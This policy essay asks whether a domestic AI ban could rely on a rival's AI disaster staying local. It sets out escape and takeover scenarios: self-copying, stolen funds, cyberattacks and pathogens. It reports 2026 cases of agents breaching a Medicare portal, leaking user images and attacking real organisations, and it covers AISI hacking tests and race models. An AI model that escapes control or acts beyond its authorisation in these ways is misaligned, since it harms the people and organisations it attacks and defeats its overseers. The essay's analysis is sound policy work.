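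Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slow loss of control, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI until they can't manage without it. This loss of control could stay inside one country for years. That would hardly reassure a country that had stopped developing AI, because its rival would still have a strong economy and army, with AI making the decisions.

Cyberattacks are harder to keep local, because companies and governments everywhere use much of the same software. Operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. A ban on AI development would not fix these flaws.

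An AI could also leave the country as a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI might steal money online, as North Korea has stolen billions, and use it to pay for copies of itself in scattered data centres. The rival's government could close the data centres on its own territory, but it would need foreign help to close the rest.

Engineered diseases may be the hardest to contain, because a small release can grow into a pandemic and cures take time to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade the immune system. Closing borders would delay the spread of an engineered disease, but few countries could keep them closed for long.

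A war could start without any AI leaving the rival's territory. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also point out that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, officials in Washington might not be able to tell whether Beijing had ordered the attack, and a ban on AI development in the United States wouldn't prevent that confusion.

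### Who was harmed in 2026

The clearest case of an AI agent causing trouble across a border happened in Australia. On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI was testing on research into public spending on medicine broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal holds national totals, not patients' histories or bank details, and that investigators found no wider damage to the network. It describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

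The Australian government didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox. The delay matters more for containment than the files do, because a country can't disconnect its networks or warn its hospitals until it knows about an escape. A rival government would have more reason than OpenAI to keep quiet about one.

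The most serious of OpenAI's incidents was the July attack on Hugging Face. The company warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and users' login details, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026). The direct victim, Hugging Face, is based in New York, in the same country as OpenAI, but developers worldwide use it.

OpenAI then began a review of its agents' past activity. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). The organisations were in several countries. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's, names three American ones: the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. OpenAI said the government data involved was public, although its agents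 had reposted some of it elsewhere. In at least 53 other cases an agent had sent a ChatGPT user's image to an outside site. The Nairametrics article also reports that a Meta model had hacked an outside organisation during a test.

Many of the effects were trivial. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers found agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. Other effects were more worrying. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

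An American model also caused trouble while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was using it. AISI found that agents in one of its routine tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. So an AI can cause harm abroad without escaping from its maker, because a foreign customer can lose control of it too.

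These incidents show that an AI accident can reach another country by chance, but not that it can do much damage there. The developers also did not permanently lose control. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after the July incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

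### What the December tests found

AISI's latest tests suggest that future escapes could do more harm. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the network, but on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

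The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Above all, nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

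But most organisations don't have a capable security team watching day and night. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. An AI as good as GPT-6.2 Astra that escaped in China could probably do the same today. It would compromise many small companies and local authorities abroad, but far fewer banks and armed forces.

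### Models that have already crossed the border

Chinese developers publish most of their best models, so copies are on computers all over the world before anyone knows what faults they have. If one of these models turned out to be uncontrollable, the disaster could start in any country where someone was running the model, including one that had banned AI development but not the use of foreign AI.

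The hacking program ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw software once people have copied it. Its developer published it in July 2026, and it relies on outside AI models to carry out much of an attack. The FBI found that the attackers used Chinese models most often, especially DeepSeek's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, and that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The developer took ARTEX down on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a paid version are still available.

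People chose the targets of these attacks, so the attacks were misuse, not loss of control. But vulnerable systems in many countries and copies that nobody can take back would also help an uncontrolled AI.

AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was worse at hacking than American models. But Haigh expects that during 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as Astra. The United States does little to check such models. Its framework for testing new models exempts Chinese ones that are free to download, according to the Center for American Progress.

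Developers can try to make a model safe before they publish it, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI tested this filtering on downloadable models that work with proteins and found it effective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. A Chinese company might therefore publish a harmless model and be unable to control what a user in another country turned it into.

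### The case for containment

The rival might lose control of a fairly weak AI through carelessness, rather than because the system is highly capable, and such a system may be unable to do much abroad. Even the best models still have clear limits. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" problems in a set of realistic hacking challenges but none of the "elite" ones, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular.

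A military project might also have few connections to the outside world. Armed forces keep their most sensitive networks separate from the internet, so an AI that escaped human control inside one of China's might wreck that network without getting out. The same separation would protect American nuclear weapons from an AI that did get out. But the separation isn't perfect. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got into an isolated network and later turned up on computers in other countries.

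An AI's need for computers may be a stronger barrier. The largest data centres are visible from space, need enormous amounts of electricity, and can't be moved. Hendrycks and colleagues think other states could sabotage them fairly easily, with cyberattacks or bombs. If an escaped AI needed tens of thousands of chips in one place, the rival's government could cut power to the chips, and if it didn't, foreign governments could destroy them.

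This argument applies better to training a model than to running one. Developers need a huge data centre to train a leading model, but they can run a copy on a small fraction of the chips. The $168 runs against AISI's network suggest that a single attack doesn't take much computing power. Cutting off the main data centre would stop an escaped AI from training a stronger successor there, but copies already on foreign computers could keep running.

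Foreign countries could prepare, too. Haigh advised British organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, repair flaws within hours, and keep tested backups. These measures would work against an escaped AI as well as against criminals. He admitted that none of this advice was new. If most organisations had followed it when they first heard it, the case for containment would be much stronger. An AI can still do real damage to a rich country. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's benefits department were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

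Finally, an early failure might end the rival's programme before it built anything dangerous to other countries. The Center for American Progress thinks that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so the Party might close the laboratories responsible. It is discouraging that American companies paused only briefly after their accidents in 2026. But those accidents hurt few people, and a government might react very differently if one of its cities had just lost power for a month.

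### The case against containment

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone on the planet, whoever built it, because nobody is close to being able to make such a system follow its operators' intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares call the competition between countries "a race to suicide". They therefore want an international ban, and accept that enforcing it might take military force.

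Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect some country to cheat on an international ban are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They believe no country would want to cheat if its leaders understood the danger. A domestic-only ban assumes a third possibility, that the project would almost certainly fail but kill or ruin only the people who started it. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out because they are writing about an AI smarter than all of humanity combined. Their argument applies much less strongly to weaker systems.

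Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that let AI take over AI research at full speed would probably lose control of it, because the safeguards on today's systems are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. The resulting AI might be as hard to contain as an adult guarded by three-year-olds. In their simplest scenario, the AI hacks into robots and uses them to spread biological weapons, then slowly rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control.

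This scenario depends on much better robots than those of 2025, which Hendrycks and colleagues, writing that year, called rudimentary. But they present it only as a baseline, and think an AI might find faster plans that rely less on robots. Their broader claim is more persuasive, because disease, stolen money and copied software all cross borders easily, and an AI would need only one of them to work.

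Chinese leaders may have the same fear about American AI. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors, because the Party believes it controls its own companies. If that is right, officials in Beijing already assume that an AI disaster in the United States could hurt them.

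### Could an AI be uncontrollable and still contained?

The local-disaster route works only if the AI is strong enough to ruin the country that made it but too weak to seriously harm another country.

An AI disaster would be uncontrollable but contained only if the AI were too strong for its own government to defeat, yet weak enough for other countries to keep out. If the strongest AI that other countries could keep out is weaker than the strongest AI that its own government could defeat, every AI that beats its own government also gets abroad, so no such disaster is possible.

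At first sight, F should be lower. The rival's government can cut off the AI's power, seize its computers, question its engineers, and send in the army without starting a war. Foreign governments can do none of this without the rival's permission or a military attack. An AI that survives everything the rival's government tries is probably strong enough to trouble foreign governments too.

F might still be higher for three reasons. The AI might have been running the rival's power grid or ministries before it failed, so it would already have access there that it would have to fight for abroad. Other countries would also have some warning if they learned of the disaster in time. Finally, the rival might lose because it refused to act. Officials might hide the failure from their superiors, or leave the AI running because the economy depended on it. H would then be low because of bad government,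 and an AI of modest strength could ruin the country.

A home country that relied on this would be betting that its rival was much worse at handling emergencies than everyone else. That bet is more reasonable against a small, badly run state than against China, whose powerful central government can close companies overnight.

The number of other countries also matters, because an AI that got established in any one of them could use that country's computers to attack the rest. Suppose 20 countries have enough chips to be useful to an escaped AI, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it out. If their chances were independent, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 succeeded. At 90% each, this would fall to 12%. In reality, countries use much of the same software, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. This makes it more likely that all of them keep the AI out, but also more likely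 that many fail at once.

If the rival's government never regained control of the AI, foreign defences would have to hold until someone destroyed it. Until then, the AI could keep looking for a way out of the country, while other laboratories went on publishing better models that it might copy or use.

AI might pass quickly through the range where it can ruin its own country but other countries can still keep it out, even if that range is fairly wide. In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested could defeat a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models could defeat a hardened one. At that speed, AI could cross the whole range within a year or two. A home-only ban that relies on a rival's disaster staying local would be safe only if the rival's project failed during that time.

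The range is therefore probably narrow, or nonexistent, for an AI that is trying to escape. It is wider for an AI that destroys the systems it already runs and has no aim beyond them, such as one that wrecks a national power grid through bad decisions. A government considering a ban would have to know in advance which kind of failure its rival would have, and it could not learn that from the 2026 incidents.

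### What evidence would change the answer

Tests with active defenders would provide the most useful evidence in the short run. If AISI put a good security team on its simulated network and the best models failed after many attempts, that would be more reason to think prepared countries could keep an escaped AI out. If the models succeeded, that would remove the best argument for containment.

The case that an AI disaster would stay within a rival's borders would be stronger if tests showed that when models copy themselves to outside computers, the copies soon fail or last only in data centres large enough for governments to find. A downloadable model that matched the best closed models in capability and ran on a few cheap machines would be strong evidence that the disaster would not stay there.

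Even if network defences improved, evidence about biology could remove the case for banning AI development at home alone. If an AI could design a dangerous pathogen and get someone to make it, other countries' cybersecurity would do little to protect them.

Foreign governments would have a realistic chance to respond to an escaped agent if the delay in detecting it fell from 84 days to a few hours. Developers could publish how long each escaped agent went unnoticed, how many countries it reached, and who stopped it. Chinese developers' figures would matter most for a domestic-only ban in the United States.

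## When is stopping alone the best reply to a rival that races?

A government deciding whether to stop alone has to compare the danger of its own project with the danger of leaving the race to its rival. In game theory, its best reply is whatever serves it best given what the rival does. Simple arithmetic shows when racing is not the best reply to a rival that races, although officials who reject a ban assume that it is, and most published models support that assumption.

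### A simple model

The following model is an illustration. It doesn't come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that one of two countries will build superintelligence first, and that everything depends on whether the winner keeps control of it. A safe win is worth 1 to the home country, and losing everything at stake is worth 0. If the home country wins, it stays in control with probability s and otherwise suffers L, the cost of lost control. Winning the race is therefore worth:

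s − (1 − s)L

If the home country bans AI, the rival wins. The rival stays in control with probability r, which leaves the home country with 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the rival loses control, a share λ of the harm spills over. The home country's position after a failure that stays entirely abroad is v. A ban is therefore worth:

r(1 − W) + (1 − r)[(1 − λ)v − λL]

A ban is the best reply when it is worth at least as much to the home country as winning the race. The country's chance of winning doesn't matter, because if it races and loses, it ends up where a ban would have left it.

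Suppose the home project has an 85% chance of staying under control and the rival's has a 20% chance. The winner takes everything (W = 1), and a disaster abroad leaves the home country as badly off as defeat would (v = 0). L measures how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is. If none of the harm from a disaster abroad reaches the home country, a ban is best when L is at least 5.7. If a tenth of the harm does, L must be at least 12.1. If a fifth does, no value of L makes a ban best.

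When L is very large, only exposure to the disaster matters. Winning exposes the home country to a 1 − s chance of the full harm, while a ban exposes it to an average of λ(1 − r) times that harm. A ban can therefore be best only if λ(1 − r) is smaller than 1 − s, which here requires λ below 0.19. The same formula applies if λ is the probability that the whole disaster crosses the border. For a ban to be best, the government would then have to be more than 81% sure that the disaster would stay abroad.

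The next table gives the L needed for a ban when v is 0.5, halfway between a safe win and total defeat. As before, s is 0.85 and W is 1.

| Spillover share (λ) | Reckless rival (r = 0.2) | Middling rival (r = 0.5) | Careful rival (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | No L is enough | 13.0 | 7.0 |

A reckless rival makes a ban easier to justify if the harm stays abroad, because the rival will probably ruin itself before it can dominate anyone. But if even a tenth of the harm spills over, the home country would be safer winning the race itself, so the rival's recklessness makes a ban harder to justify. An American official who thinks American laboratories are careful and Chinese ones reckless therefore has a good argument for a ban only if the harm from a Chinese disaster would stay in China.

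The answer is different for an official who thinks superintelligence probably can't be controlled. If each project has a 20% chance of staying under control, a ban is the best reply once L reaches 2, even when 90% of the harm spills over. But at that threshold both policies are worth −1.4, which is far worse than total defeat, so a government with these beliefs would much rather stop the rival too.

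### What the government would have to believe

To rely on the rival's failure, a government needs three beliefs: that the rival will fail, that the harm will stay in the rival's territory, and that the home country will be no worse off afterwards. Suppose L is 4, the rival is reckless, nothing spills over and v is 0.5. A ban is worth 0.4 and winning is worth 0.25, so the ban is better. It stops being better if any one of the beliefs is wrong:

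- If the rival has an 80% chance of staying in control, the ban is worth 0.1.
- If a tenth of the harm spills over, the ban is worth 0.04.
- If v is only 0.1, perhaps because the home country has lost its main supplier or a third country has taken the lead, the ban is worth 0.08.

With no spillover and L at 3, stopping alone is the best reply only if the government is at least 80% sure that the rival will fail. That threshold falls to 50% when L is 4 and 20% when L is 5. When L is below about 2.3, even certainty isn't enough, because the country would be giving up an 85% chance of a safe win.

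*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of a government that builds superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling the system and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese loss of control as bad as a Chinese military advantage. The United States therefore faces a 10% risk of the worst outcome if it builds, compared with 20% if it stops, so it builds. It would stop if it thought that more than half of that 20% came from failures that would stay in China and leave America unharmed.

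Katzke and Futerman also argue that a controlled superintelligence could endanger the country that owns it, because the few people running it could overpower the courts, the legislature and the army. A ban would remove this danger at home whatever the rival did. If the danger reduced the value of a safe win to 0.5, the L needed for a ban against a reckless rival, assuming no spillover, would fall from 3 to about 0.2.

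So far, r has been the same whether or not the home country races. But Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research, so a rival with no one to race might be more careful. Suppose λ is 0.2, L is 20, v is 0.5 and each country has an even chance of winning. A ban would not be the best reply if the rival's chance of staying in control were fixed at 20%, but it would be if stopping raised that chance to just over 30%.

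### Relying on a rival to harm itself

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the groups building AI to cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace argues that seeing other cities hurry doesn't make it wise to bring in a horse of your own. The comparison suits a domestic-only ban because the soldiers would first attack the city that let them in. A neighbour that kept its gates shut would be safe unless the soldiers went on to attack it too.

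Few formal models assume that a disaster harms only those who took the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's influential 2016 model of an AI race sets everyone's payoff to zero after a disaster, so all competitors suffer equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. An exception is *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which a disaster wipes out only the gains of the players who took risks. Even there, a careful player doesn't win the prize when a reckless one fails. It keeps only the smaller benefits it collected during the race, so a country that stays out doesn't necessarily win after a disaster that harms only its rival.

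It is also unclear why the rival would keep going. If both governments had the same evidence that the project would ruin the rival, the rival should stop. If it keeps going, either the home country knows something the rival doesn't, or the rival is willing to take risks that look foolish from outside.

An experiment makes it more believable that a rival would race towards its own ruin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe development could bring disaster on themselves. They did not choose it significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, once the researchers accounted for earlier moves and who was ahead. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game. The home country would fall behind after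 a ban and feel the same temptation to develop unsafely.

A government that counts on its rival failing also has a reason not to help the rival avoid failure. In the simple model with W = 1, v = 0.5 and no spillover, anything that makes the rival's project safer leaves the home country worse off. The home country could use a ban to do safety research, but it would lose by sharing the results. If a tenth of the harm spilled over, sharing would benefit the home country once L was above 4.5.

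### When a leader can afford to pause

Roussel and colleagues built a model that gives an exact threshold for pausing while a rival races. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe (s = 0.85), and pausing carries none but slows the state down. Besides W and L, the model includes the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, and σ, which measures how much luck affects who wins. When σ is small, even a modest lead almost guarantees victory. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins.

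They sort the results into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause because racing is too dangerous.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each would pause if it were confident that the other would too.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Subversion is the closest of the four to a domestic-only ban. A leader should pause against a racing laggard if:

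L ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)P_lose − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

P_lose is the leader's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. Racing against an opponent that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. The table shows the formula's results when W is 1.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if it pauses alone | L needed for the leader to pause alone | L needed for the laggard to pause alone |
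|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | 18% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.3 | 82% | Below zero | 17.8 |

A threshold below zero means the leader should pause even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the loss of the prize. At a gap of 0.3, pausing gives the leader an 82% chance of a safe win. Racing gives it a 95% chance of winning, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe win is 81%.

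The threshold is quite sensitive to the other inputs. At parity, it falls from 8.9 to 5.9 if W drops from 1 to 0.7, and to 2.2 if W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2. A larger σ means luck matters more, so a racing rival gains less by cutting corners.

The "pause" that these numbers seem to favour is much milder than a ban. A state that pauses can still win the race, and at a gap of 0.2 it usually does, so pausing is closer to careful development than to closing the laboratories. If a state that paused could not win, no value of L would justify pausing while the rival raced, as long as W was above zero. This is because Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe harms everyone and that both states run the same 15% risk when they race, so a country that stopped completely would face the same danger from its rival and give up the prize.

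### Why a good case for stopping together may not justify stopping alone

Much of the debate over the AI race is about what kind of game it is. The games usually proposed differ in a country's best reply to each choice its rival could make.

| Game | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Trust dilemma, or stag hunt | Hold back | Race |
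| Chicken | Race | Hold back |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back |

Researchers who say that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma usually mean that it is a trust dilemma. That would make a treaty easier to sustain, because neither country would want to cheat if it trusted the other to comply. But in both games, a country whose rival is certain to race does best by racing too. A domestic-only ban can be the best reply to such a rival in Harmony, in chicken (where each country prefers to do the opposite of the other), or for one side in a lopsided game such as Subversion.

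*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A, the other receives a smaller amount, B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that stays at the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game, in which neither country would want to accelerate if the other stayed at the baseline pace. Chicken would require, among other things, that the slower country be more likely to finish first, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic.

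Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains an extra 2.4 on average but loses c, so it should hold back if c is above 2.4. If the rival accelerates, the country still gains an extra 2.4 by accelerating, but it loses c whatever it does. It should therefore accelerate whether c is 1 or 1,000, because holding back alone doesn't reduce the danger.

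The same is true of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore cooperate if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. But if it knows the rival will race, it should race as well, because it then gets 1 instead of 0.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on LessWrong in August 2026, reaches the same conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, both sides are equally likely to win, losing is as bad as winning is good, and the winner has a probability q of losing control of its AI, which would mean doom. If doom is d times as bad as winning is good, a mutual halt is stable when q is at least 1/(1 + d). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it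 is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI restrictions, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but in the safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act. A country that held back could therefore do nothing once its rival had succeeded. The post shows that a mutual halt can still be stable. But Ash's objection remains strong against a ban at home alone, since such a ban could leave a country unable to respond to a rival's success. In the post's model, a country that stops while its rival builds faces the same chance of doom, and is certain to lose if doom doesn't come.

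*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) rules out stopping alone more directly. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. The definition leaves out the harm from an uncontrolled AI, so it can't be used to work out how great that harm must be to justify a pause.

### When a second project adds to the danger

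Most of these results depend on the assumption that a second racing country adds no danger. If a second racing country does add danger, a country that stops alone makes itself safer, even if its rival continues.

Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which two accelerating countries cause more harm than one. In the example with A at 10 and B at 2, holding back alone would then be the best reply if the second country's acceleration added more than 2.4 to the harm.

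In a comment, the LessWrong poster similarly argues that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, the game could become Harmony over a range of probabilities, with each country wanting to pause whatever the other did. The post itself assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the winner can stop any later system.

A simple extension of the post's model shows how wide the range could be. Suppose each AI has an independent probability q of being uncontrollable, and a loser's uncontrollable AI causes doom with probability m even when the winner's AI is safe. If doom is d times as bad as winning is good, stopping alone is the best reply when q × m × d is at least 1. With d = 9 and m = 50%, q must be at least 22%. With d = 9 and m = 10%, no q is high enough.

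The size of m is hard to estimate. A safe superintelligence might easily contain a weaker rogue system, in which case m would be close to zero. But with two projects, there are twice as many laboratories from which a rogue system could escape before either country wins. A government could therefore have a reason to stop even if it expected the rival's disaster to spread, provided its own project would add enough to the total risk.

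### Races that unfold over time

All the calculations so far treat the race as a single choice, but a country could stop for a year and then reconsider. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which two players can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both players depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. They wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

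In the pacing strategy, a player that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. When the risk is high enough, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy. The leader is then willing to stop alone for a while, even though a disaster would hit both players, because the follower's weaker AI adds no risk until it catches up.

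Pacing, or slowing down to match safety research, is better for two tied players roughly when the risk from racing is greater than the extra profit growth that racing brings. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both players race, and safety research advances at half their racing speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by 10% a year, so pacing is better if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 10% a year. When this risk is low, both players race.

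Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a leader could wait before losing its lead. The follower starts six months behind. Each month it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, and it also makes progress through its own research. In this scenario, the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

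Gan also finds that slowing down alone can make the world less safe. When the follower races, the leader can lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe by capping its monthly risk or by delaying its use of new models for research, but either policy raises the chance that a catastrophe happens somewhere. Both policies slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so this result is another case of the reckless-rival problem.

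A mutual pause does better in Gan's model, because neither country falls behind while both continue safety research. But the pause may not last, since chips keep accumulating, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to break out. In the main example, the two countries can sustain an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

Restraint can also become more attractive when countries choose repeatedly and can punish each other for racing. Abraham and colleagues show that two countries can both stay at the baseline pace for a long time if each would accelerate permanently as soon as the other did. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the ordinary returns from AI then matter more than the prize for reaching AGI first. The result supports a pause that ends if the rival doesn't follow, because a country that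 stops permanently whatever its rival does can't threaten to accelerate.

### What the models leave out

Most of the models have only two players. If the United States stopped and China's project failed, a third country or a company based elsewhere might still build superintelligence. This would lower v, the home country's position after the rival's failure. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make even a mutual moratorium harder to sustain.

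The models also treat each state as a single person with consistent aims. A real government could conclude that a ban was the best reply and still fail to pass one because companies lobbied against it or an election was near.

Most of the models allow only two policies, racing and holding back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also considers sabotage and finds that in a single round the United States and China would sabotage each other, even though both would grow faster by cooperating. If a country that had banned AI at home could sabotage its rival with little harm to itself, it wouldn't have to choose between joining the race and letting the rival win.

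The most serious weakness is that nobody knows the right numbers. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely and have never seen a superintelligence. L is even harder to estimate because it compares a catastrophe with a victory, and nobody has experienced either. With a reckless rival, no spillover and v at 0.5, racing is the better choice in the simple model if L is 2, but a ban is better if L is 4. Two officials who agree on everything about China could still disagree about a ban because one considers losing control twice as bad as the other does.

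## What happened when countries gave up other technologies alone?

Nobody has measured the quantities that models of an AI race depend on, but historians know what rivals did after countries gave up other technologies alone. The US Congress ended an American supersonic airliner project, and Germany closed its nuclear power stations, mainly because of cost or public opposition. During the Cold War, the United States also gave up biological weapons and a nuclear-powered missile, even though the Soviet Union might have built both. None of these decisions depended on a belief that a rival's project would end in disaster.

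### The airliner that Congress stopped paying for

In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France together were all developing supersonic airliners. The American design, by Boeing, would have been larger and faster than the Anglo-French Concorde, carrying 250 to 300 passengers at about three times the speed of sound. The US government had agreed to pay 75% of the development costs.

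Opponents of the American supersonic airliner objected to its cost, to possible damage to the ozone layer, and to sonic booms. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration tested public tolerance by producing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, but stopped early after residents complained of damage. Airlines doubted that the aircraft would make money. President Nixon wanted to continue, but in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, and the project ended.

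America's rivals got their supersonic airliners into service but gained little from them. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, until June 1978. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it, and British and French taxpayers never recovered the development costs. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s. The United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which kept Concorde off routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

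Some of the harm fell on countries other than those that built the aircraft. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing its six Soviet crew members and eight people on the ground. Concorde sold poorly, but if airlines had bought hundreds, any damage to the ozone layer would have affected Americans too.

This is a good example of the backlash route. The public disliked the technology, and the country stood to lose jobs and prestige but not security. The country could also reverse the decision later, and an American company, Boom, now hopes to have a supersonic airliner in service around 2029.

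### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out its reactors, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010. In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, about 9,000 kilometres away. Within days, Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the anti-nuclear Greens. In June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

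Germany's ban on nuclear power suggests that voters can get a valuable technology banned even when it is already widely used, since reactors had supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity. It also suggests that an accident abroad can trigger a ban. But many Germans had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and the Fukushima accident would probably have had less effect without decades of campaigning.

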